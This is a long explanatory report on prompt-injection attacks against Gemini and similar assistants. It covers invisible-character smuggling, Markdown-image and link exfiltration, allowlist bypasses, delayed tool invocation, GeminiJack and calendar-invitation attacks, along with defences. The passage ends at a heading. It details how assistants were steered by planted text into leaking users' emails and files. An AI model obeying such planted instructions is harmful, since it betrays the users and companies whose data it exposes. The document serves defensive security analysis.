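A program can delete every tag character (U+E0000 to U+E007F) in a few lines of code, but AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains how a simple filter can fail. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can place a complete tag character between the two halves of another. When the filter deletes the complete character, the outer halves join to form a new one. Amazon's engineers solve this by repeating the deletion until the text stops changing and by deleting stray halves.

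Deleting the whole block of invisible characters does little harm. Their main current use is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which is a black flag emoji followed by invisible letters and a closing tag. For England, the letters are "gbeng". Without the invisible characters, the model receives a plain black flag.

But an attacker can switch to other invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a way to encode any text with two of them, one for 0 and the other for 1. Graves tested a similar code that uses eight invisible characters for each letter. GPT-5.2 had almost never followed instructions written in tag characters, but it followed those written in this code in about 70% of cases when it had Python and a hint.

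A filter that deleted every invisible character would stop these codes too, but would damage ordinary writing. The two characters in Graves's code are the zero-width space and the zero-width non-joiner. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words. The non-joiner keeps apart letters that would otherwise connect, as Persian spelling sometimes requires. A related character, the zero-width joiner, selects letter forms in Indian scripts and combines some emoji into a single image.

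Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages make. Rehberger's scanner, which Embrace The Red describes, gives a high warning for an unbroken run of more than ten tag characters. The English flag emoji has only six, so it doesn't trigger that warning, but the hidden text "It is optional" would. A hidden command of ten characters or fewer would also escape it, but an attacker can't ask for much in so few. When Rehberger scanned two public collections of add-on instructions for AI agents, the hits were mostly normal emoji, plus a few test files for security scanners.

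Software could also make the characters visible. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes a change to the Unicode standard under which programs would draw a "missing character" symbol in place of any misplaced invisible character, such as a tag character outside a valid flag. It lists prompt injection as one reason for the change. The change would preserve flags and Persian spelling. Anyone who opened a poisoned invitation would see a row of symbols after the title, though this would help less against a zero-click attack.

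### Comparing what people see with what Gemini receives

Deleting unusual characters doesn't remove white or zero-size text, because its letters are ordinary. To look for such text, a defender can render the document as an image, run text recognition on it and compare the result with the text extracted for the model. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspect.

This takes more computing than extracting text alone, and software makes mistakes when it reads words from pictures. Legitimate documents also contain plenty of text that doesn't appear on the page, such as speaker notes, image descriptions for blind readers and the preview lines hidden at the top of newsletter emails. If the comparison removed all of it, Gemini could no longer use a presenter's notes to explain a set of slides.

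Figueroa suggests a simpler filter that looks for zero-size, transparent or white text in incoming emails and removes the text or cancels its styling. The filter needs some care, because white text is readable on a dark banner. Figueroa also suggests telling the model to ignore anything formatted to be invisible, but that can't help much if the model receives only the extracted words without their formatting.

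Text can also be hidden from the assistant and shown to people. In December 2025, the security company LayerX tested a web page with a custom font that displayed different letters from those in the underlying text. The assistants received video game fan fiction, while a person saw steps that, if followed, would have given an attacker control of their computer. When LayerX asked Gemini and ten other assistants whether the page was safe, all of them said it was. The test didn't involve theft through Gemini, but it shows that defenders can't assume a document's extracted text matches what a person sees.

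FireTail's chief executive advised companies to turn off Gemini's automatic access to employees' Gmail and calendars while the tag-character problem lasted, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. This keeps Gemini away from text hidden there by any method, but employees lose the answers about emails and meetings that many of them wanted Gemini for.

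### Instructions in plain sight

An attacker doesn't have to hide the instructions. The calendar attack that Android Authority (2026) reported in January used natural language inside a normal-looking invitation. A victim who reads such an invitation may mistake the instructions for a colleague's request to summarise the week's meetings.

Hiding instructions can make an attack easier to catch. A long run of tag characters in a meeting title has almost no innocent explanation, so a simple program can find and delete it. An attack written as a visible, polite request for a summary contains nothing unusual, so to recognise it a filter would have to determine who wrote the request, whom it was meant for and whether Gemini's user wanted it carried out.

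## By what routes can data leave once Gemini has been steered?

Gemini's reply goes to the user, so an outsider who gets Gemini to follow planted instructions still needs a separate channel to receive any data.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls the route by which data gets back to the attacker the "return channel" and counts it as one of seven components of an attack. Data theft requires a return channel, but an attacker who only wants to destroy data or damage a reputation doesn't need one.

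Most exit channels work because a web address can carry data as well as a destination. The part after a question mark passes details to the website, such as the words someone typed into a search box. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends the whole address when it requests a page, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If an attacker can get a model to write private text into an address on the attacker's website, and any program then requests that address, the text ends up in the attacker's log.

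### Images

Chat assistants usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for formatting such as bold text, links and images. An image in Markdown is a short description followed by the picture's address. The theft works as follows:

1. The planted instructions tell the model to put an image in its reply and to add private text from the context window to the end of the image's address.
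2. The model writes the reply, including the image.
3. The application converts the Markdown into HTML, and the user's browser requests the picture from the attacker's server so that it can display it.
4. The server logs the address, and the attacker reads the private text there.

The user doesn't need to do anything after asking the original question, because browsers load images automatically. The server doesn't need to return a valid image. When Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Copilot Chat, no image appeared in the conversation, but the request still reached the researchers' server.

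An address can't contain ordinary spaces, so software replaces each one with a code, usually the three characters "%20". "Budget review" becomes "Budget%20review". Suppose the attacker wants an email of 3,000 characters, 500 of which are spaces. If the other 2,500 characters stay as they are, the length of the encoded email is:

2,500 + (500 × 3) = 4,000 characters

A real email would come out somewhat longer, because commas and some other punctuation also become three characters. An attacker can save room by telling the model to write each space as a plus sign, which would keep this example at 3,000.

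One reply can carry several emails of this kind. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor tested Superhuman Mail, an email application with its own AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that a single reply leaked the full text of multiple emails, and that PromptArmor also extracted parts of more than 40 emails in one reply. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and hadn't opened the attacker's message.

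That user had little to notice. In a related attack on another Superhuman product, the image was a single grey pixel. The browser's network log recorded the full address, including the email text, but few people look at that log.

### Google Bard in 2023

Johann Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, used the image route against Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, shortly after it gained access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how they put instructions disguised as a legal department's notice in a Google Doc. Once the user brought the document into a conversation, Bard copied the first 20 words of that conversation into an image address.

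Other chatbots had needed only instructions, but Bard didn't put the text in the right place until the document included worked examples. The published version was the tenth attempt.

The browser then refused to load the image. Google's site had a Content Security Policy, a list of domains from which a page may load images and other material, and Rehberger's server wasn't on it. But the list allowed every address under google.com and googleusercontent.com. Google Apps Script, a service for automating Google's office applications, lets outsiders write small programs and run them at addresses on those domains. Rehberger wrote one that copied any text in its address into a Google Doc, and set it to accept requests from anyone. Bard's image now pointed to a permitted Google address, so the browser requested it and the conversation text appeared in Rehberger's document.

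Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September 2023. When he asked about it on 19 October, Google confirmed it had fixed the problem. The Content Security Policy hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger concluded that Google was probably filtering out attempts to put data into the image addresses. Willison (2023), a software developer who collects such cases, called it the first reported prompt injection attack against Bard's access to personal documents.

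The demonstration extracted a few words of chat history, not emails or files. The user also brought the attacker's document into the conversation, so the attack was not zero-click in the sense used for GeminiJack. Rehberger foresaw a zero-click version, in which an attacker shares a document without the victim's consent and Bard finds it during a search.

Other Google AI products still had the image flaw after Google fixed it in Bard. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists it in Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab, and Rehberger's posts about the last three date from the year after the Bard fix. GeminiJack used the image route again in 2025.

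### Comparing the exit channels

An image is convenient for an attacker because it needs no click and leaves little trace. The other channels differ in what the victim has to do, how much data they can carry and what someone might notice afterwards.

| Exit channel | The victim's part | Data capacity | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the reply | None after the question | Several emails in one reply | Perhaps a tiny or missing image; the address in the browser's network log |
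| Link in the reply | Clicking it | As much as fits in an address | The link itself, and its address if the victim checks it |
| Page opened in a browser by a tool | None, unless the product asks for approval | As much as fits in an address, repeated for each page | A page on the screen; usually an entry in the browser's history |
| Browsing request in the background | None, unless the product asks for approval | As much as fits in an address, repeated for each request | Often nothing in the reply; a record of the tool's use, if the product shows one |
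| Writing somewhere the attacker can read | None, unless the product asks for approval | A long text, or whole files if sharing settings change | A new event, message or comment, or a changed setting, which stays until someone removes it |

The capacities are rough because they also depend on how much private text the model has retrieved and how accurately it copies that text. An address can also expose a file much larger than itself by including a link to it. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in which the leaked text could include download links that worked without a login, so the attacker could fetch the files directly.

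### Links that the victim clicks

If an application blocks images but still displays links, the attacker can put the private text in a link's address and give the link a harmless label, such as "Click here". The victim has to click the link, so this isn't a zero-click attack. The attacker can also hide the text in the address by using invisible characters. Rehberger describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in February 2024, that hid email data in a link this way. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

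The security company Tenable used a link to take data from Gemini's Search Personalization Model, which tailored Gemini's replies to the user's past Google searches. The instructions came from a web page rather than a shared file. A script on the page started Google searches in the visitor's browser, with instructions for Gemini in the search terms, and interrupted each search after Google had logged it but before the results loaded. Long searches didn't work, so the researchers split the instructions over several, and found that flooding the search history with copies made the attack more reliable.

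When the victim later typed "Hello" to Gemini, it replied with a link containing information it had saved about them. The data left only if the victim clicked the link. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025, according to its *Gemini Search Personalization Model*. Google withdrew the vulnerable model, and Tenable published the finding on 25 July after agreeing to several delays while Google worked on mitigations.

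Google has tried different ways of making links safer. In Colab, its browser-based tool for writing and running code, clicking a link first opened a confirmation page. But Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains skipped this page, including links to Apps Script programs like the one used against Bard. Google went further with Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises technical logs for Google Cloud customers, after a report in December 2024. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that log summaries stopped turning addresses into clickable links, so users would see the full address and have to copy it into a browser.

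For Gemini itself, Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service rates as suspicious. Checkmarx pointed out that this only catches addresses already known to be dangerous, so an attacker can register a new domain. Checkmarx reported the link attack on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Tenable had written on 30 September that Gemini redirected links through a google.com address and no longer handled them as before. Checkmarx's post shows the image attack on Copilot Chat but doesn't demonstrate the link attack on Gemini, so it's unclear how much the redirection would have hindered an attacker.

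Some applications remove the need for a click. Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams can fetch a page to show a preview as soon as its link appears in a message, so the attacker only has to get an AI agent to post the link. PromptArmor warned in February 2026 that people who talk to agents through messaging apps can lose data this way, and that one agent, OpenClaw, was exposed by default when used through Telegram.

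### Pages that a tool opens

Many assistants can open web pages themselves. If planted instructions make an assistant open an address containing private text, the data leaves before the assistant has written a reply.

Some tools do this in a browser that the user can see. In October 2025, Willison described how the browser company Brave had tested Fellou, a browser with a built-in AI agent. A web page made the agent open the user's Gmail, read the title of the latest email and visit the attacker's site with that title in the address. A watchful user could have seen the pages change, but by then the agent had already sent the title.

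Other tools fetch pages in the background and pass only the text to the model. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini's browsing tool, which is one of these, could leak data. Gemini refused when the researchers asked it to send the user's saved information to an outside website. They then opened "Show thinking", which displays the steps Gemini takes before answering, and saw the form of the internal command it used to start browsing. They wrote a new request in that form, asking for a summary of a page whose address had a placeholder for the saved information. Gemini filled in the placeholder and requested the page, which sent the test victim's private data to the researchers' server.

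The test leaked saved information and location, not the contents of Gmail or Drive. Tenable listed access to connected Google services as a potential consequence but didn't demonstrate it. The test also started from a prompt the researchers wrote for Gemini, so a real attacker would have needed another way to deliver the instructions, such as the poisoned search history.

According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Gemini didn't ask for confirmation before sending the data. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, Google announced a fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked. Google said only that the change prevents exfiltration through browsing in indirect prompt injections, without explaining how the tool now distinguishes safe addresses from dangerous ones.

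*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that a request that leaks data can look to the agent like ordinary browsing, which makes the two difficult to tell apart. Looking up a train timetable, for example, also puts the user's details, such as a station and a date, into a web address.

### Writing where the attacker can read

An assistant that can create or change things can leak data without contacting the attacker's server. It can email the attacker, or write the data somewhere the attacker already has access to. McHugh gives the example of IdentityMesh, an attack that posted the contents of private emails as a public comment on GitHub. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes an attack in which Gemini wrote the data into the description of a new calendar event, which the attacker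 could read in many company set-ups.

Changing access permissions can release even more data. Rehberger's catalogue includes a ChatGPT add-on called Chat with Code, which a malicious web page could steer into making a user's private GitHub repositories public, without needing to copy any of the code.

These methods leave more evidence than an image does, since the comment, event or altered setting remains. This evidence may not look suspicious, though, because the assistant made the change with the user's own account. A security team looking for connections to unknown servers wouldn't find any.

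### Why blocking images leaves the other routes open

An image filter acts on the reply when the application renders its Markdown, but a browsing request happens earlier and may leave nothing in the reply. Tenable's researchers had seen that Gemini restricted images and links, so they looked for a way to send data through a tool instead.

On 13 June 2025, when Google published its post about blocking external images, Tenable's browsing report was almost two months old. Google didn't confirm a fix for the problem it described until five days later.

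Checking the text of replies doesn't solve the problem either. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested, in a local set-up without Gemini, an AI agent that automatically fetched previews of web addresses. Planted instructions caused an outgoing request in about 89% of runs, while the agent still gave the user a harmless answer. Checks that looked only at the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The paper also tested splitting the private data over several requests, which could get past defences that inspect each request separately. Splitting made the attack less reliable and reduced Leak@1, a measure of leakage, by 73%.

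A company can also block a route in one product and leave it open in another. In November 2025, Willison shared a report that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak data through Markdown images, five months after Google posted about blocking them in other products.

### Why lists of trusted domains fail

Allowing an assistant to contact only a list of trusted domains may not stop data from reaching outsiders. The attack on Bard got past such a list because Google's domain also hosted programs that outsiders had written, so the domain name did not show who would receive the data.

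PromptArmor used the same weakness against Superhuman Mail more than two years later. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google also hosts Google Forms. A form's owner can create a link that fills in and submits an answer, so the researchers had the assistant use such a link as an image's address. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the victim's emails to the researchers' form. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December 2025, three days after the first report.

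Data can also leave through allowed services other than large office suites. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, instructions planted on a web page made Antigravity's browser agent send out passwords and code. Willison explains that Antigravity limited its browser to a list of domains, but the default list included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork had a list that looked stricter, but it allowed Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork used the attacker's access key, so Claude uploaded the victim's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

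A trusted domain can also forward requests elsewhere. OpenAI notes that many legitimate websites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first domain may miss the final destination. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's policy permitted a Teams address that fetched link previews, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the request to the attacker. Domains can change owners too. Noma Security, the company behind GeminiJack, found that the policy for Salesforce's AI agents still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain and received the data.

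OpenAI's answer, published in January 2026, is to check the complete address. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically if a separate crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found it on the public web. An address that a model has just assembled from someone's email won't be in the crawler's records, so ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user before opening it.

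This blocks the 4,000-character address in the earlier example, but small leaks remain possible. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes an attacker who publishes 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and waits for the crawler to find them. Planted instructions then tell the model to spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. Sending the 3,000-character email this way would take about 2,500 requests, even without its spaces, instead of one image request.

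A short secret needs far fewer. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used a letter-by-letter method on Claude, whose web tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic stopped the tool from following those links. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. An attacker with one page per letter then couldn't spell "Anna", which repeats letters, but could get around the limit by publishing several pages for each letter.

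## How did GeminiJack take data from Gemini Enterprise?

Like the 2023 attack on Bard, GeminiJack sent data out through an image. The Bard attack copied a few words from a conversation in progress, whereas GeminiJack first made the assistant search the company's files for valuable data.

Noma Security found the flaw during a security assessment, and its security research lead, Sasi Levi, made it public. The flaw affected Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search.

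### One question about budgets

The attacker writes an ordinary-looking Google Doc about budgets, adds instructions for Gemini and shares it with an employee. Noma told SecurityWeek that the attacker can share the file "without notification", so the employee may not know it exists. The attacker can also use an email or calendar event, and Security Affairs mentions that the instructions can go in an email's subject line.

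Some time later the employee types "show me our budgets". Gemini Enterprise retrieves the finance department's real budget files and the attacker's document. Noma said that "any employee" could set off the attack this way. Since Gemini Enterprise retrieves only what the person asking is allowed to open, this presumably means any employee with access to the document. If the attacker shares it with a large mailing group instead of one person, many more people could set off the attack by asking about budgets.

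The context window now contains two requests, and Gemini acts on both. It collects the budget information for the employee and runs a second search for whatever the attacker's text names, such as "emails from the sales department" (an example from SC Media). This search runs with the employee's permissions and can cover Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected parts of Workspace.

Gemini then replies with the budget information the employee asked for, so nothing seems to have gone wrong. The reply also contains an image tag whose address ends with the results of the second search. In TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat*, Levi explains that Google "didn't filter HTML output", so the tag still worked in the browser. When the browser requests the image, it sends the results to the attacker's server.

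*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a January 2026 paper that catalogues attacks of this kind, says that "merely sharing" a document or invitation triggered the theft, which leaves out the employee's question. It does, however, class GeminiJack as dependent on retrieval, like EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agents. Because the attack depends on retrieval, the next question about budgets can retrieve the document again and start another theft unless someone removes it.

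### What the second search adds

An outsider usually doesn't know the names or locations of a company's files. A second search lets the attacker use one subject to trigger the attack and steal material about another. Without it, the attacker could take only what the employee's question had already brought into the context window, which in this case would be budget files.

An attacker could have used general search terms, such as "confidential", "legal", "salary" and "API key", which SecurityWeek lists as examples. An API key is a code that lets one program use another, so a stolen key might give the attacker access to systems that Gemini couldn't reach. If the search matches by meaning as well as exact words, a search for "salary" could also find a file called "Pay review 2025".

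General words also have a drawback. Many companies put "confidential" at the bottom of every email, so a search for it could return hundreds of unimportant messages, and only the best matches would fit in the context window. "API key" is a better choice because few documents contain the phrase without a reason. The name of a planned acquisition could work even better. An attacker who didn't know the name might find it in the data from a first theft, and could then plant a second document with instructions to search for it.

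### What Noma demonstrated

Noma published a step-by-step proof of concept and a video. According to SC Media, the video shows information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search. Levi told TechNadu that the team had taken "lengthy emails" but hadn't verified the maximum size. This is good evidence that the whole chain worked, from the planted item to the attacker's server, and that it could extract more than a name or a password.

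The larger claims go beyond this evidence. Security Affairs reports that a single injection could take years of emails, a full calendar and entire document repositories. In Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise*, Levi also says attackers could easily take entire repositories. These claims describe everything Gemini could search, which is much more than one reply could carry.

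The image's address is part of the reply, so Gemini has to write out every character of it. An email of 3,000 characters came to about 4,000 in the earlier example of an encoded address. Suppose an employee receives 20 emails of that length on each of 250 working days. One year of email would then need:

20 × 250 × 4,000 = 20,000,000 characters

A single question about budgets could realistically leak a few important emails but not the whole archive, because Gemini would have to fit the year's 5,000 emails into its context window and then write them all out in one answer. An attacker could ask for summaries instead of full texts, or collect a little each time an employee triggered the document. If each reply carried ten full emails, collecting all 5,000 would take 500 replies, even with no repeats.

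The press accounts also omit how often the attack worked, how many attempts Noma made, and whether it tested documents, invitations and emails equally. Noma's description covers Workspace data, but Elad Luz of Oasis Security warned in TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* that a company's connected sources may also include non-Google systems. The second search might have reached those systems too, but Noma's published examples don't show it.

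These accounts also contain no evidence that a criminal used GeminiJack against a real company, though some summaries suggest otherwise. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents that uses AI to classify news articles. The flaw was labelled an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, based on nine of the eleven articles listed, and a "hazard", meaning that harm was possible, based on the other two. One of those two was SC Media's article, which reports no actual harm, according to the label's explanation. All eleven articles cover the same research, so the different labels probably reflect the journalists' wording, and "hazard" fits the evidence better.

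### Noma's interest and Google's confirmation

Nearly all the technical detail comes from Noma, which sells protection against attacks like this one. TechFinitive quotes the company's claim that its platform can "secure and govern your AI and Agents". Security Boulevard reports Levi's view that the only way to stop such attacks is to add a layer of security that analyses prompts, which matches Noma's business.

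Noma's own findings suggest that prompt analysis is one of several defences against GeminiJack. The attack needed the browser to load an image from the attacker's server, so blocking external images would have broken this version even if Gemini had followed every instruction. Prompt analysis might catch variants that send the data out another way.

Most of the outside experts quoted in the coverage also work for security companies. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, for example, told Expert Insights that an assistant that can read across Workspace becomes "a new high privilege access layer". That describes the design fairly, but Soroko was commenting on Noma's result and didn't report an independent test.

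Google told SecurityWeek that it had mitigated the vulnerability and that Noma's description of the findings was accurate. This supports Noma's account of the basic mechanism, because Google had the most reason to object if Noma had got it wrong. SecurityWeek doesn't report Google endorsing the estimates of how much data an attacker could take, or saying whether anyone had used the flaw.

The GeminiJack coverage mentions no dispute between Noma and Google over how serious the attack was, but Noma did have such a dispute with Grafana, which makes a tool for monitoring computer systems. In 2026 Noma reported GrafanaGhost, a similar image-based attack on the tool's AI assistant. Grafana fixed the image flaw but disputed its severity. According to daily.dev, Grafana said that the attack needed significant user interaction and that the assistant had warned the user. Noma said the attack took fewer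 than two steps and ran silently.

### When did Google know?

Noma reported the flaw to Google on the day it found it, but accounts differ on the date. Security Affairs gives it as "05/06/25", which could mean 5 June or 6 May 2025. SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine put the report in June, while TechNadu dates it to 6 May and SecurityWeek also puts it in May. Journalists probably read the same numerals in two ways, and the coverage doesn't settle which reading is right.

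The rest of the timeline is clearer:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June (or 6 May) | Noma finds the flaw and reports it to Google |
| August | Google confirms that it has received the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine |
| By November | Noma and Google resolve the issue, according to SC Media |
| 8 December | Noma publishes its findings |

Noma published the flaw 186 days after reporting it if the June date is right, or 216 days after if the May date is right. Either way, Noma reported the flaw before Google's 13 June post about blocking external images.

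Google's fix took about five months from 5 June, although Security Affairs says the company "quickly addressed" the issue. Google may not have started work right away, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it confirmed receipt only in August. The coverage doesn't explain the delay.

Other articles make the repair sound later than it was. *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025), dated 11 December, says Google "is scrambling to contain" the flaw, but later describes the changes Google had already made. *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (Expert Insights, 2025) says Google documented its fix in an advisory on 9 December. Expert Insights may have confused this with Noma's report from the previous day, because Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the fix's technical details.

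### Were millions of people exposed?

Ticong's article says in its headline and text that "millions of users were affected", but gives no figure or source. The headline also refers to "Google Workspace AI", which suggests Gemini in Workspace rather than the products where Noma found the flaw.

A Gmail account or Workspace subscription alone didn't expose a person to GeminiJack. Their employer also had to use the vulnerable search product and connect it to Workspace data, and the employee had to ask it about the right subject. Gemini Enterprise is easy to confuse with Gemini in Workspace because the attacker could plant the instructions in Workspace and steal data from it. Security Affairs adds to the confusion by describing Gemini Enterprise as a product that brings AI features into Gmail, Calendar and Docs, which sounds more like Gemini in Workspace.

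A better estimate of the number of people at risk would therefore count only the employees who used the product, had Workspace data connected and could receive files, invitations or emails from outsiders, rather than all Workspace users. Neither Ticong nor the other coverage of Noma's report gives that count. Customer figures published after the October relaunch wouldn't provide it either, because the product was still called Agentspace for about four of the months between Noma's report and the repair.

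The word "affected" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company used the vulnerable software or that an attacker stole its data. A large company might have had thousands of employees using the software without having any of their data stolen. The evidence supports the claim that GeminiJack exposed organisations using a particular product, but it doesn't establish how many.

### What ordinary security tools would see

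Noma said the attack triggered no traditional security tools. The reasons differ from tool to tool.

Mail filters look for dangerous links, attachments and known scams, but GeminiJack's instructions were plain language. James Maude of BeyondTrust, a company that sells access controls, told TechFinitive that they "are not executable code or scripts containing malware", which is what traditional controls scan for. If the attacker shares a document without sending a notification, there may be no email to scan.

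Endpoint protection, which monitors the programs on an employee's computer, wouldn't help much against this attack. The employee asks a question in a browser, and the browser loads a picture. The attacker doesn't install anything or log in with a stolen password. Checking who opened which file wouldn't help much either, because Gemini uses the employee's own permissions.

Data loss prevention software checks for private information leaving a company, for example in an email attachment. According to Expert Insights, it would detect only a routine AI query followed by a normal image load. That is likely in many companies, but the software could find the stolen text in the image's address if the company inspects complete web addresses. If the connection is encrypted, the company would have to decrypt the traffic first, and an attacker could tell Gemini to scramble the text. The software might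 still flag an image address that was thousands of characters long.

A company could also follow TechNadu's recommendation to block connections to any domain it hasn't approved. This would have stopped an image request to an unknown server. It wouldn't necessarily stop a request sent through a trusted service, as the attacks on Bard and Superhuman Mail showed.

### What a log could reveal

A log of the assistant's own activity would show more, because it could connect the employee's question to what happened next. In April 2026 Levi told CyberScoop, in an article about the Grafana flaw, that ordinary tools can't tell whether a user or a planted instruction caused an AI's outgoing request. Levi recommended monitoring what the model was asked, what it retrieved and what it did. For the budget question, a log that recorded all of this might look like the following invented example:

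| Stage | Entry in the log | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "show me our budgets" | None |
| First retrieval | Four finance files and one document owned by an outside account | The employee has never opened the outsider's document |
| Second search | A search of Gmail and Drive for "salary" | The employee didn't ask about salaries |
| Reply | Budget information and an image | The image is on a domain the company doesn't use |
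| Browser request | An image address of 4,000 characters | The address contains text from an email |

The last entry would have to come from the browser or the company's network because the assistant doesn't send that request, so investigators would need to match two sets of records by time and user.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause. Clients share documents that employees haven't opened, and an assistant may run several searches to answer one question. A search for "finance" would make sense for a question about budgets, so an attacker could avoid suspicion by choosing a term close to the employee's subject. But an outsider's document, an unrequested search and a long address on an unfamiliar domain, appearing together within a few seconds, would justify an investigation.

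Security Buzz's *What GeminiJack Reveals About Enterprise Risk* argues that companies should monitor what an AI is asked to read as well as what it produces. Levi goes further, telling SC Media that effective detection requires inspecting everything that enters the assistant's context, including retrieved documents and tool output. Investigators would need the retrieved text to see why Gemini searched for "salary". A log of file names alone would lead them to the outside attacker's document, but the attacker owns it and could edit or delete the instructions before anyone looked.

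A log that keeps the full text would contain employees' questions and passages from the company's most sensitive files, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as those files.

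## How did calendar invitations expose meetings and emails?

GeminiJack affected a search product that companies set up for their staff. Two other attacks used Google Calendar invitations against assistants that people ask about their day. The first, which Nassi and colleagues reported to Google on 22 February 2025 and published that August, made Gemini open a web page whose address contained the titles of the user's meetings. The second, which the security company Miggo published in January 2026, made Gemini copy a day's meetings into a new calendar event. In some organisations, the attacker could read that event.

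### The orchestrator and its agents

In the Gemini app and Google Assistant, a model that Nassi and colleagues call the orchestrator divides a request into tasks and gives each task to an agent, a component with tools for a particular service. At the time of their tests, the orchestrator was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. The Calendar agent can look up, create and delete events. The Google Home agent controls lights and heating, and on some phones a Utilities agent can open other apps.

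Google had limited what an agent could do if it read something hostile. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent couldn't call the Utilities agent itself. Each agent also kept its working context private and passed only its output to the orchestrator.

But the Calendar agent's output included event titles, so an attacker's title reached the orchestrator along with the real ones. The attackers' titles began with text that imitated the labels at the end of an event list, apparently so that the orchestrator would treat the rest as instructions rather than part of the calendar. The orchestrator then started the other agent, as Google's rule allowed.

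### Waiting for "thanks"

Gemini had another safeguard, which Johann Rehberger found in November 2023 while testing Bard. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that instructions in untrusted material could make the assistant use its flight, hotel and YouTube tools, but not the tool that opened the user's emails and documents. But this block lasted only one turn (one user message and the reply to it).

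Rehberger bypassed the block by writing an instruction for Gemini to follow on the next turn. In a test email, Rehberger told Gemini to search the user's Drive for a document about cats when the user next asked for something. The user asked Gemini to retrieve the email and then sent another message. Gemini then found the document and brought its text into the chat.

Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the technique works because Gemini treats the user's later message as a direct request for the planted action. In the post's demonstration, a document made Gemini ask the user a question. When the user answered "yes", Gemini saved false facts about them to its long-term memory, including that they were 102 years old.

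Neither test sent anything to an outsider. According to the first post, the impact would be high if someone found a new way to get data out, or if Gemini gained tools that could write content. The attack by Nassi and colleagues got data out in a new way, and Miggo's attack used a tool that could write content.

Google had known about delayed triggering for about 15 months when it received the invitation study. In most of that study's attacks, the planted action ran only after the user typed "thanks" or a similar word. Many people thank an assistant after getting an answer, and they wouldn't expect that to open a web page. Avoiding such words isn't a reliable defence, because an attacker can choose a broader trigger. In a test that deleted a calendar event, the trigger was any English word of more than two letters.

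### How two invitations leaked six meeting titles

The meeting theft needed two invitations, with part of the instructions in each title. It worked as follows:

1. The user asks Gemini about their meetings, and the Calendar agent returns the attacker's two titles with the genuine ones.
2. Gemini follows the first title and starts its reply with a web address, which it labels as a source. The address ends with the names of that day's events. The usual list of events comes next.
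3. The user types "thanks".
4. Gemini follows the second title and uses the Utilities agent to open the address in the phone's browser.
5. The attacker's server logs the address.

The logged address contained six titles that the researchers had made up for the test, such as "classified meeting" and "secret meeting". The titles and the plus signs between them came to 95 characters. They didn't include times, guests or descriptions, but an outsider who read a title like "Redundancy talks, Leeds office" would learn something that most of the company's employees might not know.

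Nassi and colleagues tested the attacks on their own accounts and sent Google videos of them. They showed that the full chain worked on Google's live products but didn't report a success rate. A user might have noticed the attack, because the reply began with an unfamiliar address and the browser then opened a page the user hadn't asked for, but by then the data had already been stolen.

This method of sending data out worked only in Gemini's Android app and Google Assistant, because it relied on Android's permissions for opening other apps. On the web or an iPhone, the same invitation titles might still have made Gemini write the address, but the user would presumably have had to open it.

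### How one email leaked another's subject

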